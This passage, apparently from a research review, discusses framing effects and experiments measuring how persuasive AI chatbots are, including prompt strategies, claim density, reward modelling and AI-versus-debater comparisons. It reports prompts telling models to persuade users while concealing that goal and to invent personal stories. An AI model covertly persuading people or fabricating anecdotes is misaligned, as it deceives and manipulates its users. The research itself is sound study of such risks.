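If the speaker had said "half full" instead, the same calculation would give 0.22. The amount of water is the same either way, but the listener has good reason to think that the first glass has been draining and the second filling. Someone deciding whether to look for a leak would be sensible to react differently to the two descriptions.

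Similarly, if a surgeon says that 10% of patients die, rather than that 90% survive, a patient might infer from the wording that the death rate is higher than usual for such an operation. Responding to equivalency framing looked like a mistake only because the wording seemed arbitrary, and if the wording is informative, the patient may be reasoning quite well.

*The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024), a long review of the research, describes framing effects in general as a sensible response to messages that communicate different information. Flusberg, Donnelly and colleagues (2026) later tested what happens when someone is called a victim. Many people treated the label as relevant information and adjusted their judgements, but others drew no such conclusion or gave more weight to other evidence. Leakage therefore seems to explain some people's responses to a frame,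 but not everyone's.

This explanation can also be tested. If it is right, the wording should stop mattering when the listener already knows whether the glass started full or empty, or knows that the speaker chose the words by tossing a coin. Any effect that remained would need another explanation.

Equivalency framing can still do harm. The patient's inference is sound only if the surgeon chose the words for the usual reasons. A surgeon who mentions deaths to put the patient off states a true figure but may still create a false belief, which is a case of paltering.

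### Wording and whether people believe a statistic

Wording can also affect whether people accept a stated fact. Lindgren, Lindholm and colleagues (2022), in *Trusting the Facts*, showed 2,726 Swedes 15 correct statistics about climate change, vaccines and immigration. Each participant saw some in positive terms and others in negative terms. One statistic was that about 25% of animal and plant species are under threat of extinction, or equivalently that about 75% are not. Participants gave 39,811 ratings of how credible the statistics were.

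On a scale from 0 to 1, participants rated the negative version of a statistic as truer than the positive version by 0.10 on average, although the two versions must be either both true or both false. Lindgren and colleagues point out that favourable wording usually improves attitudes, however. People rate a steak more highly when they read what percentage is lean than when they read what percentage is fat. Describing a policy's results positively may therefore make the policy look better but the figures harder to believe.

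Another kind of leakage may explain the gap. People may have learned that trustworthy information, especially in the news, tends to be negative, while politicians and advertisers tend to describe what they promote positively. In an earlier experiment by Thomas Koch and Christina Peter, people were more likely to guess that negative statistics came from a news report and positive ones from a political speech.

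Lindgren and colleagues tested this by telling some participants that the statistics came from the news media. That reduced the gap only from 0.11 to 0.10, and the reduction was no larger among people who trusted the media more. If negative wording mattered mainly as a clue to the source, naming the source should have reduced the gap more.

Existing opinions mattered much more. The gap differed by about 0.30 between people at opposite ends of the opinion scale, three times the average gap. Negative wording gained the most credibility among people whose views it matched, such as opponents of vaccination reading about a vaccine's failures.

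This means framing and information can work together. A fact usually has to be believed before it can change someone's evaluation of a policy, so its wording may partly determine how much it persuades.

### Which way different people move

The weighted sum suggests another way to tell emphasis from information. If a speech moves some weight from free speech to public safety, the change in attitude is:

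change = weight moved × (evaluation of safety − evaluation of free speech)

The direction of the attitude change depends on what the listener already believes. If a speech about safety shifts 0.2 of weight from free speech to safety, the overall attitude of the council member from the earlier example (+1 on free speech, −1 on safety) falls from 0 to −0.4.

A colleague might think that a ban would send the marchers into streets with no police, so allowing the rally is good for safety (+0.5). He might also think that hate speech deserves no protection, so allowing the rally is bad on that count (−0.5). He starts at 0 too, but the same speech moves him to +0.2, so its emphasis has pushed the two of them in opposite directions.

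Information about safety should not do this if both people believe it and understand it the same way. If news of a police plan raises each person's evaluation of safety by 0.4, and both give safety a weight of 0.5, both attitudes rise by 0.2.

Coppock finds that different groups of people generally shift their views in the same direction when they see the same information. In one experiment, some participants read an opinion piece by Senator Rand Paul proposing a flat tax. Democrats and Republicans started far apart, but both moved towards his proposal by half a point to a full point on a 7-point scale, in an online sample and among policy professionals. Across many experiments, a typical treatment moved most groups by around 5 percentage points in the direction of the information. The published book, Coppock (2022), describes backfire, where people move away from the information, as "rare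 to nonexistent".

This fits an information account well, and some of the evidence comes from studies that other researchers call framing experiments. Coppock reanalyses two of them, one by Hopkins and Mummolo and one by Chong and Druckman. The original researchers described their treatments as frames, but Coppock counts them as persuasive information.

Emphasis could still be the cause when groups move in the same direction. Coppock mostly compares groups such as Democrats and Republicans, not people who evaluate the same consideration in opposite ways. If nearly everyone thinks a Klan rally is worse for public order than for free speech, stressing public order will move nearly everyone the same way. Coppock says his experiments show whether information changes attitudes but not how. A better test would ask people beforehand how they evaluate each consideration, then stress one without adding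 facts, and see whether they split as the two council members do.

### Holding the facts constant

To test the claim that information dominates framing, an experiment must vary emphasis while keeping the facts constant, and vary the facts while keeping emphasis as constant as possible. For the welfare proposal, some versions could give readers the same quotations and figures and change only the headline, the order and the amount of repetition. Other versions could keep the jobs headline and add or remove evidence about jobs. A factorial experiment, which tests every combination, would also show whether facts persuade more when they support the consideration the headline stresses.

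Emphasis is easier to isolate than information. A headline can stress jobs without adding a fact, but a new fact about jobs also draws attention to jobs. Instructing a chatbot to persuade with facts and evidence can also change both what the user learns and what the conversation emphasizes, because its replies include some facts and leave out others.

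## Facts against other persuasion strategies in AI conversations

Instructing a chatbot to argue with facts makes it more persuasive than instructing it to listen closely, tell stories or appeal to moral values. The main evidence comes from experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. When other researchers forbade models to use facts, the models lost most or all of their persuasive effect.

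As comparisons between instructions, these results are strong, but they are much weaker as evidence about framing.

### Eight instructions

The experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025 on Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. The headline figure of 76,977 participants is the number of responses. These came from 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once.

One of the 707 policies was reaching net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if that made food, fuel and housing more expensive. Before the conversation, participants also explained their rating in writing. The smallest of the 19 models could run on a laptop, while the largest, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, were among the most advanced at the time. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

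The researchers gave every model the same basic prompt, which was to win the user over to a stance, strengthen agreement among users who already held it, and not reveal this goal. They also randomly assigned one of eight additional instructions. The table shows how many points more or less each instruction moved people than the basic prompt did, averaged across the experiments.

| Strategy | What the prompt told the model to do | Effect relative to the basic prompt |
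|---|---|---|
| Information | Lead with the best evidence, focus on facts the user is unlikely to know, cite studies and experts | +2.29 |
| Mixed | Choose freely among the six other named strategies | +1.37 |
| Debate | Combine many kinds of argument and rebut objections, like a professional advocate | +1.26 |
| Norms | Show that people like the user, and people the user respects, already agree | +0.04 |
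| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 |
| Storytelling | Tell emotional stories about particular people and invite the user's own | −0.02 |
| Moral reframing | Find out the user's moral values, then argue that the policy serves them | −0.78 |
| Deep canvassing | Ask open questions, reflect the answers back, and only then make a case | −1.53 |

Deep canvassing comes from door-to-door campaigning, where David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested it in a field experiment published in 2016. The debate prompt lists 13 devices that researchers identified in transcripts from the UK Parliament, including metaphor, common sense, talk of a crisis and comparisons with other countries. The storytelling prompt calls for a story about someone the model recently spoke to online, and the model would presumably have to invent that person.

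The instructions overlap a lot. The storytelling prompt calls for relevant facts, the norms prompt calls for statistics on local support, and the deep canvassing prompt allows evidence once the model understands the user's view. The information prompt calls for analogies and a logical case as well as data. The experiments therefore compared models that led with facts to models that had another task first, rather than comparing facts with no facts.

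### How much the information prompt gained

Models given the information prompt moved people 10.60 points relative to the control group, 27% more than the 8.34 points with the basic prompt. Between 2% and 4% of participants dropped out after the researchers assigned them to a condition. Counting them as people who didn't move reduces the information prompt's advantage from 2.29 points to 2.20.

The mixed prompt came second, with a gain of only 1.37 points. Models given this prompt could have used the information strategy for the whole conversation, since the prompt described it in nearly the same words as the information prompt. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap, because the 95% intervals don't overlap (1.84 to 2.75 for the information prompt and 0.92 to 1.81 for the mixed prompt). The models may have chosen less effective strategies, or switching between strategies may have made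 all of them less effective. Either way, they did not use their most persuasive approach, so a test that only tells a model to be persuasive will understate how persuasive it can be.

The information prompt ranked first in three of the four sets of conversations. In the first set, which covered only ten issues and included some very small models, the debate prompt gained 1.97 points and the information prompt 1.41. Both figures have standard errors of about half a point, so that order could easily be due to chance.

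The information prompt also increased persuasion much more for some models than for others. In the third experiment, GPT-4.5 moved people 15.5 points with it and 10.5 points with the other prompts, a gain of 5 points. The gain was 3.5 points for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o and 1.9 points for the August 2024 version, though the difference between these two gains was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056).

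Even so, much of the persuasion happened whichever instruction the model had. Deep canvassing came last, 1.53 points below the basic prompt, but still had an effect of roughly 6.8 points. That is nearly two-thirds of the information prompt's effect, and it came from conversations with few fact-checkable claims.

The attitude scale may also have slightly favoured the information prompt. One of its three items asked whether the policy would have good consequences, which is partly a factual question. Evidence about a policy's results bears directly on that question, while an appeal to loyalty or fairness may not. Analysing the three items separately would show whether this affected the results.

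### Knowing the user in advance

Much of the public worry about AI persuasion has been about microtargeting, which means tailoring a message to the individual. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of doing it. In the first experiment, they gave the model the participant's starting rating and written explanation. In the second, they trained models further on example conversations, about half of which included personal details such as age, education, party and trust in AI. They also gave the personal details to a reward model, a second model that picks the reply it predicts will persuade most.

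Across the three methods, personalization added an average of 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5. No method added more than a point in any experiment. The benefit is therefore probably real but very small, about a fifth of the gain from the information prompt.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* notes that microtargeting relies on different groups responding differently to the same message, and that researchers dispute whether they do. Coppock found that groups mostly move in the same direction by similar amounts, so personalizing a message should add little.

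But any conversation is already somewhat personal, because even a model that knows nothing about the user beforehand can answer each objection the user types. The comparison measures only what advance knowledge adds, so it doesn't imply that a generic leaflet would work as well as a tailored reply.

### Taking the facts away

An information prompt could work for reasons largely unrelated to information. For example, it includes an instruction to present material authoritatively, and sounding like an expert might be persuasive on its own. Forbidding the model from using facts and measuring how much of the effect remains tests the role of facts more directly.

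*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, reports experiments around two national elections in 2025. In Canada, 1,530 people talked to a model arguing for either Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre. In Poland, 2,118 people talked to one arguing for either Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki. Participants rated their preference between the two candidates from 0 to 100. The figures below are the gap in preference between people who talked to opposing models.

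| Election | Gap with the usual instructions | Gap without facts | Share of the effect lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 10.0 points | 4.2 points | 59% |
| Poland | 9.9 points | 2.2 points | 78% |

These gaps combine the effects of two models pushing in opposite directions, so they can't be compared with the 10.60 points for the information prompt, which is measured against a control group. With the usual instructions, each model moved people about 5 points towards its own candidate. Without facts, the Canadian models moved them 2 to 2.5 points, the pro-Trzaskowski model 1.9 and the pro-Nawrocki model 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

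Even Nawrocki's own supporters moved 3.3 points towards his opponent after talking to the pro-Nawrocki model without facts. A weak argument for someone's own side may reduce their support for it, much as weak frames sometimes backfired in Chong and Druckman's experiments. However, this is a before-and-after comparison, and supporters start near one end of the scale, with more room to move away from it than towards it. Some of the movement may therefore have nothing to do with the model.

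Forbidding the models to use facts had a less consistent effect on how people said they would vote. It clearly made the pro-Poilievre model less persuasive among Canadians, but the reduction was not statistically significant for the pro-Carney model or for either candidate in the first round of the Polish election.

A bigger problem with the no-facts instruction is that it also told the model to avoid reason-based strategies, which on a plain reading means arguments as well as statistics. A model that can neither cite the number of peaceful rallies nor explain why free speech matters has few ways left to persuade. The losses of 59% and 78% therefore come from removing both facts and reasoning.

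This may be part of the reason forbidding facts reduced persuasion so much more than assigning a strategy like deep canvassing did. A model assigned deep canvassing could still reason with people and bring in evidence later.

Lin and colleagues' experiment before the 2024 US presidential election had no such condition, but it did vary the topic of conversation. Some of the 2,306 participants discussed the candidates' policies, and others discussed the candidates' personalities. The gap between the pro-Harris and pro-Trump models was 2.9 points overall. If the policy and personality groups were about equal in size, the gap was roughly 3.8 points for policy and 1.9 for personality.

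This result could count as a framing effect, since discussing policy instead of character is a choice of emphasis. But a model can offer different facts when discussing tax plans than when discussing temperament, and the same problem makes older framing experiments hard to interpret.

Effects were much larger for a 2024 Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, which most people had presumably thought less about. Among 193 people without extreme views on the measure, those who talked to a model arguing for a yes vote ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those who talked to one arguing for a no vote. New information should matter most when people start with little, and voters had already heard a great deal about Harris and Trump. Candidates and ballot measures also differ in other ways, including how much party loyalty is at stake.

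In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both sets of experiments, Vargiu and Nai (2025) add that supplying factual information was among the strongest predictors of successful persuasion across 27 rhetorical strategies. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the no-facts condition because the researchers did not randomly assign the 27 strategies. For example, a curious participant who asks many questions may get more facts from the model and also be easier to persuade.

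#### Conspiracy beliefs

*Just the facts* describes another removal test, in which 1,297 people who believed a conspiracy theory talked to GPT-4. The researchers varied the conversations in eight ways. GPT-4 still reduced belief when participants knew it was trying to change their minds, when they were told to debate it, and when it kept its explanations short. It reduced belief even when it offered factual information without otherwise trying to persuade.

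Only the version in which GPT-4 was told to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence had no detectable effect. Assuming equal groups, each version had about 160 people, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed, but the contrast with the other versions is still striking. Here facts look necessary for persuasion and, judging by the version that merely informed people, close to sufficient.

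This may not carry over to politics. Conspiracy theories are claims about what happened, and people who believe them usually have some supposed evidence in mind, so the natural way to argue with them is to offer better evidence. Someone's view on university tuition fees depends on what they think is fair as well as what they think is true, and a persuader might change their view of what is fair without changing their factual beliefs.

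A related experiment suggests that the effect does not depend on people's attitudes to machines. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found that the AI was no less persuasive when it was described as an expert, which implied it was human. The researchers take this as support for the view that the facts are what persuade people, and suggest that a human who could recall the same material as calmly would be equally persuasive.

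Facts still need a credible source. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less persuasive when people perceived it as biased, in short conversations where it tried to correct their misconceptions about economics. This resembles Druckman's finding that a frame worked in the *New York Times* but not in the *National Enquirer*.

### Where facts had no clear advantage

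Some experiments have found little difference between persuasion strategies. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) tested whether a message persuades better if it is fitted to the person (customization), and whether it persuades better if people think it through (elaboration). Interaction with a model should encourage elaboration. In two studies on controversial American issues, all versions were about equally persuasive, with no clear advantage for customized or interactive messages over a generic one.

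The customization result fits the tiny personalization effect above. The interaction result does not fit what Hackenburg and colleagues found when they compared conversations to a 200-word message written by the same model. GPT-4o's message moved people 6.1 points, and a conversation moved them 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 3.6.

Sample size may explain part of the disagreement. In the second set of conversations in the *Science* experiments, each instruction had about 3,200 participants, and the standard error on the information prompt's gain was 0.4 points. With 300 participants per instruction, a more ordinary size, the standard error would have been about 1.3 points, and the experiment would more often than not have missed a true gain of 2.3 points. These differences are modest, and detecting them reliably takes thousands of participants.

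An experiment on election denial is harder to reconcile with the general pattern. Dialogues that tailored information to the person worked as well as those that tailored the argument to the person's values. Whether someone stole an election is a factual question, so information should have had its clearest advantage there.

One possible explanation is that people who deny an election result have already heard the standard rebuttals, so more evidence adds less than usual. If so, facts lose their advantage on familiar disputes. Another is that the values-based dialogues may also have contained plenty of facts, in which case the experiment did not test facts against values.

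### Whether the other strategies got a fair trial

Moral reframing might have done badly because it is a weak strategy, or because the models were bad at it.

To check whether the models followed their instructions, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o read 1,000 of the conversations and score, from 0 to 100, how much of each strategy was present. The assigned strategy scored highest under every instruction. The researchers advise readers to treat these scores with caution because one AI was scoring another and no human checked the results. A high score for moral reframing would also show only that a model attempted it, not that it did it well.

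The short format probably put moral reframing and deep canvassing at a disadvantage. The prompts for both begin by exploring what the user thinks, which leaves little time to make a case in a conversation of about seven turns. A model prompted to use information could start making its case on its first turn. A longer conversation might narrow the gap. People might also find sympathy hollow when it comes from a machine rather than a human canvasser. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this second possibility and say that their results don't show these strategies to be less effective in general.

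In the third experiment, which used only advanced commercial models, deep canvassing fell 3.5 points behind the basic prompt, compared with about 0.7 points in each of the two preceding sets of conversations. That counts against the idea that deep canvassing was simply too difficult for weak models. But a stronger model can also do better with the basic prompt, which leaves it free to do whatever it does best. The newest model in the experiments dates from March 2025, so later models may also be better at the listening that deep canvassing requires.

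Each strategy also had only one wording. If two equally reasonable prompts for moral reframing can differ by a point, the 0.78-point gap between moral reframing and the basic prompt could reflect the wording rather than the strategy. Testing several wordings of each strategy would settle this, as would giving the same instructions to experienced human canvassers. The 3.8-point gap between the information prompt and deep canvassing is harder to attribute to wording.

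### What this leaves open about framing

Moral reframing differs from emphasis framing, so its poor result doesn't necessarily count against emphasis framing. An emphasis frame adds weight to a consideration that already favours the policy, whereas the moral reframing prompt instructs the model to find a value the person already gives a lot of weight and argue that the policy serves it.

Suppose a council member gives public safety a weight of 0.7 and thinks allowing the rally would be bad for safety. A model using moral reframing has to change her evaluation by convincing her that the rally would be good for safety, which is hard without a fact such as the police plan. If the model offers no such fact, the attempt may fail for lack of information. We couldn't infer from that failure what would have happened if the model had tried to make her care more about free speech.

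The norms prompt also mixes facts with another persuasion strategy. "Most people in your area support this" is a factual claim, and it can teach people something they didn't know.

The information prompt leaves plenty of room for framing because it tells the model to lead with the most compelling evidence but leaves the selection to the model. A model arguing for the rally might cite figures on how many rallies pass peacefully, while one arguing against it might cite the cost of policing. Both would be following the prompt while stressing different considerations. Either could also report that 95 rallies in 100 had no injuries or that five in 100 had injuries, because none of the eight instructions controlled equivalency framing.

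The experiments therefore show that a model told to lead with facts usually persuades better than one told to lead with another strategy. They don't separate the effect of the facts themselves from the effect of how the model selects and words them, because no condition held the facts constant and varied only the emphasis.

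## How the number of factual claims relates to attitude change

The information prompt changed more than the number of facts in a conversation, so its success doesn't show that the facts caused the attitude change. To look at the facts more directly, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o count the fact-checkable claims in every conversation. This count, the information density, agreed fairly well with counts by professional fact-checkers.

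Conditions with more factual claims were usually more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. But the researchers randomly assigned prompts, not the number of claims, so something else that changed with that number could explain the effect.

### Eight prompts, eight averages

These are the averages from the third experiment, which used only advanced commercial models:

| Prompt | Claims per conversation | Average attitude afterwards (0–100) |
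|---|---|---|
| Information | 21.8 | 74.5 |
| Debate | 12.8 | 72.8 |
| Mixed | 12.4 | 73.6 |
| Norms | 12.0 | 70.8 |
| Storytelling | 6.9 | 70.9 |
| Basic | 4.3 | 71.7 |
| Deep canvassing | 2.4 | 68.2 |
| Moral reframing | 2.1 | 69.9 |

The last column gives attitudes rather than effects, but thanks to random assignment, a gap between two rows is a gap in persuasive effect.

The prompts that produced the most claims were mostly also the most persuasive. The norms prompt is a clear exception. It produced nearly three times as many claims as the basic prompt but was 0.9 points less persuasive. It also produced almost as many claims as the mixed prompt, which was 2.8 points more persuasive. Many of its claims were presumably about who else supports the policy, and these seem to persuade less than claims about what the policy would do.

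To summarize the pattern, the researchers used a meta-regression, which fits a line to averages from several experiments while allowing for the uncertainty in each one. They had eight prompts in each of four sets of conversations, or 32 pairs of averages, and fitted this:

average attitude = starting level for that set + 0.30 × average number of claims

The sets used different models and issues, so each set gets its own starting level, and the slope comes from comparing prompts within a set. The slope's 95% interval is 0.23 to 0.38.

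In the table above, the information prompt produced 19.4 more claims than deep canvassing. The line predicts a gap of 5.8 points, and the actual gap was 6.3. The information prompt also produced 17.5 more claims than the basic prompt, which predicts a gap of 5.2 points, but the actual gap was only 2.8. The basic prompt did much better than you would expect from its four claims.

The correlation, which measures how closely the averages follow a line, was 0.77, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99. (The July 2025 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues gave 0.76, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99.) The interval runs from almost no relationship to an almost perfect one because the correlation compares only eight prompts. The slope looks more precise because it draws on 32 averages, but these come from the same eight prompts in four sets, so any weakness peculiar to the norms prompt would affect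 all four.

The relationship may also not be linear. Straight lines fitted separately to the four sets of eight averages have slopes of about 0.40, 0.42, 0.38 and 0.26 points per claim. The last slope comes from the third experiment, where the information prompt averaged about 22 claims, while no prompt in the other sets averaged more than about 9. The lower slope would fit the twentieth claim adding less than the fifth, though the third experiment also used different models.

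The researchers repeated the analysis, replacing the claim count with how strongly participants agreed that they had learned a lot. The correlation with attitudes rose to 0.90, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.00, so the pattern is unlikely to be an artefact of how GPT-4o counts claims. This result is weaker evidence about cause, because people who have just changed their minds may infer that they learned something.

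### How much of the difference claims account for

Besides the prompts, the conditions differed in the model, its training, and whether it had personal information about the participant. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in persuasion across all these conditions was associated with information density.

They did this in two stages. First, they trained a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, to predict the number of claims from the condition alone. The prediction for each conversation came from trees that were not trained on that conversation. Then they predicted each person's final attitude from the predicted number of claims, the person's starting attitude, and which experiment the person was in.

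The analysis is right to use the predicted number of claims instead of the actual count, because the predicted number depends only on the randomly assigned condition. The actual count depends partly on the participant, since curious people draw out more claims and may also be easier to persuade.

The share of variation then comes from comparing three regressions:

share = (fit with predicted claims − fit without them) ÷ (best fit using the condition − fit without claims)

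Across all conditions, the predicted number of claims accounted for 44% of the differences in final attitudes that the condition explained beyond starting attitudes and the experiment. Among models that AI companies had trained themselves, the share was 75%. A hypothetical example shows how this share is calculated. Suppose starting attitudes and the experiment explain 60% of the differences in people's final attitudes, and adding everything about the condition raises this to 62%. If adding only the predicted number of claims raises it to 60.88%, the share is 0.88 ÷ 2, or 44%.

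So 44% is a share of the differences between conditions, not between people. Most of the differences between people have nothing to do with the chatbot.

The 44% is also an upper estimate of the claims' own effect, because it includes the effect of anything else that varies with the number of claims. If the information prompt also makes a model sound more authoritative or write longer replies, and people respond to that, the effect still counts towards the 44%. The method would isolate the effect of the claims only if changing the prompt or model affected attitudes solely through the claims, and the norms prompt shows that such a change can affect attitudes in other ways.

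### Larger models and further training

Model size and training give some further tests of the 0.30 slope, because they changed both claims and persuasion.

To isolate the effect of model size, the researchers took open models they could train themselves and gave each the same training in ordinary conversation. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, shifted people's attitudes by 1.2 points, which is barely distinguishable from zero. The largest, with 405 billion, shifted them by 8.7 points. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to build a model added 1.83 points, with an interval from 1.42 to 2.25.

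Among models that companies had trained in their own ways, the same increase added only 0.32 points (interval −1.18 to 1.85). Grok-3 and GPT-4.5 were less persuasive than the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, though both were probably much larger. Companies don't publish these sizes, so the researchers relied on outside estimates.

Pooling all the models gives 1.59 points per tenfold increase, which means that a hundredfold increase would add about 3.2. An update to GPT-4o did more than that. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. OpenAI had changed how it trained the model, and one visible result was that the new version made far more claims:

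| Model | Claims, information prompt | Effect, information prompt | Claims, other prompts | Effect, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10.9 | 10.4 | 2.9 | 8.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 22.3 | 15.5 | 8.3 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 27.8 | 15.4 | 9.4 | 11.8 |
| Grok-3 | 35.3 | 11.8 | 13.0 | 9.0 |

With the information prompt, the update to GPT-4o added 17 claims. At 0.30 points per claim, that predicts a gain of 5.1 points, and the actual gain was 5.0. With the other prompts, the update added 6.5 claims, which predicts a gain of about 1.9 points, but the actual gain was 3.3.

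Making more claims does not always make a model more persuasive. Grok-3 made the most claims in both conditions, but with the information prompt it was 3.7 points less persuasive than GPT-4.5, which made 13 fewer claims. Grok-3's claims were also the least accurate of the four models', which may or may not explain why it was less persuasive.

The researchers also trained models to persuade. For reward modelling, they trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations and had it pick the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn.

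This raised the open models' persuasive effect by 2.32 points, from a baseline of 7.3. A model with eight billion parameters rose 51%, from 5.9 to 9.0, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone without access to the best commercial models could therefore use a small model and get much of the same persuasive power.

Reward modelling also increased the number of claims, but only by 1.15 per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that predicts a gain of about 0.35 points, roughly a seventh of the actual gain. Hackenburg and colleagues cite the increase in claims as further support for the role of information, but most of the improvement must have come from something other than the number of claims, such as choosing better claims or answering objections more directly.

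Reward modelling had a smaller effect on the companies' own models, adding 0.63 points on average. The researchers suggest that these models' candidate replies were too similar for choosing among them to make much difference. Reward modelling also chose only among replies to the same prompt, so it could not replace a moral appeal with a set of statistics. A version that could might work better.

A second method, training the open models to imitate about 9,000 especially persuasive conversations, added only 0.42 claims and a statistically insignificant 0.26 points of attitude change.

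Finally, the researchers estimated how persuasive the best combination of model, prompt, training and personal information could be. They used a random forest to pick the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive. These moved people 15.9 points and contained 22.5 claims on average, compared with 9.4 points and 5.6 claims across all conversations. The extra 17 claims would predict about 5 of the extra 6.5 points.

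### Debaters against chatbots

If persuasion depends largely on producing facts quickly, a chatbot should beat even very good human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* between October 2025 and May 2026. Participants rated one of ten UK policies, had a text conversation with a person or a model without being told which, and rated the policy again. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, all used the information prompt.

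The human persuaders had strong incentives. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies by vote, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000 and a bonus for each conversation. Another group was roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people who entered an online persuasion tournament.

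| Persuader | Effect compared with a non-political chat (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 12.9 |

The AI's lead held on all ten policies. The researchers also estimated an effect for each persuader, and the largest was 9.9 points, for a coached debater. Each persuader had at most a few dozen conversations, so these estimates are noisy, and the method pulls them towards the group average to compensate. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were nominally above the AI's, but chance alone would have produced about 16.

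In *This House Debates AI*, an earlier study, Llama 3.1 405B roughly matched 20 experienced human debaters, winning 51.2% of 100 Oxford-style debates against them. The model was older, and its task was also different. Judges decided who had argued better, which they could do without changing their own minds. In the newer experiments, the debater's only audience was the person they had to persuade.

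The chat rules probably hindered the human persuaders, who couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing while their partner was writing. The researchers had a good reason to ban pasting, which was to stop people using AI-written replies, but a real campaigner would have her best statistics ready to send.

### Coaching the debaters

Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its prompt. They could also reread their own conversations, see how much they had changed the other person's attitude in each one, and ask what the AI would have said at any point.

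After the coaching, the persuaders wrote messages 19% longer and made about 1.6 more claims per conversation. That was a 54% increase, which implies a rise from about 3 claims to about 4.6. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, but the interval ran from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive.

That result is weak evidence against the information account. At 0.30 points per claim, 1.6 extra claims would add only about 0.5 points, and the experiment was far too imprecise to distinguish an effect that small from zero.

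The debaters had good reason to make more claims and had just watched an opponent win by doing so, but they still made only about an eighth as many as the AI. Before coaching, a debater's message averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second.

### Slowing down the AI

The researchers then limited the AI to the debaters' message length and speed, telling it to write about 51 words per message and delaying each message by about 92 seconds. Models tend not to follow exact word limits, so the researchers adjusted the target every day. For example, if messages had averaged 60 words halfway through, the target for the second half would fall to 42 to bring the overall average back to 51. The messages ended up averaging 55 words.

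Slowing the AI reduced its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The slowed AI changed attitudes by 4.2 points less than the unrestricted AI (interval 2.8 to 5.5).

The earlier slope of 0.30 points per claim predicts a loss of 7.5 points from 25 fewer claims, which is well outside that interval. The actual loss was smaller, at 0.17 points per claim. Diminishing returns could explain this, because the claims that disappeared were the thirteenth to the thirty-seventh, which would have added less than the first twelve. The smaller loss also fits the shallower slope in the third of the earlier experiments. But the models, issues and participants had changed too, so some of the difference may have other causes.

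The slowed AI persuaded less than the unrestricted AI, even though it made more claims per word. It wrote about 350 words per conversation (6.4 turns of 55 words each), with around 3.4 claims per hundred words. The unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words, with around 1.9 claims per hundred. Persuasion here seems to depend on how much information people receive over the whole conversation, not how concentrated it is.

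People's ratings of their partner changed in a similar way. Slowing the AI reduced their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each. Ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood fell by 6 to 7 points. People also found the slower version more human.

This is close to an experiment on the number of claims an AI makes, because the researchers deliberately shortened the AI's messages and the number of claims fell by two thirds. But a 55-word message also has less room to explain a statistic, answer an objection or give an example, and the long delay may have annoyed people or given them time to think of a reply. The experiment shows that the AI's lead depends on length and speed together, but not that the claims were the important part of what the researchers cut.

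The coached debaters made about 4.6 claims per conversation and the slowed AI made about 12, yet the two were equally persuasive. If the number of claims explained everything, the AI should still have been more persuasive. Each of the debaters' claims must have been more persuasive on average, or the debaters must also have persuaded people in some other way.

### Thirteen conditions on one line

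Hackenburg and colleagues also plotted the persuasive effect of 13 groups of human and AI persuaders against the average number of claims each group made. They put claims on a logarithmic scale, on which going from 5 claims to 10 counts the same as going from 10 to 20, so the line they fitted assumes that each additional claim adds less than the one before. The line explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between the groups (R² = 0.89).

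A line relating the number of claims to attitude change fitted about equally well among the human groups alone and among the AI groups alone. Checking them separately matters because if AI makes more claims but persuades better for some unrelated reason, the difference between humans and AI could be enough to make a line fit well across all the groups. But there were only four human groups, and four unrelated points would fall that close to a line about 6% of the time.

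The predicted effect of coaching is larger on a logarithmic scale. Cutting claims from 37 to 12 reduced attitude change by 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points for every halving. At that rate, the debaters' 54% increase in claims should have produced a gain of about 1.6 points instead of 0.5. The observed gain of 1.0 falls between the two predictions, and its interval includes both.

The researchers then tested whether AI was still more persuasive than people after adjusting for the number of claims. When they excluded the slowed AI, humans were 0.9 points less persuasive than AI at the same number of claims (interval −3.0 to 1.1). When they included it, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive (interval −0.1 to 3.0). Statistically, then, the number of claims can account for most or all of the AI's lead, and there is slight evidence that human claims are slightly more persuasive each.

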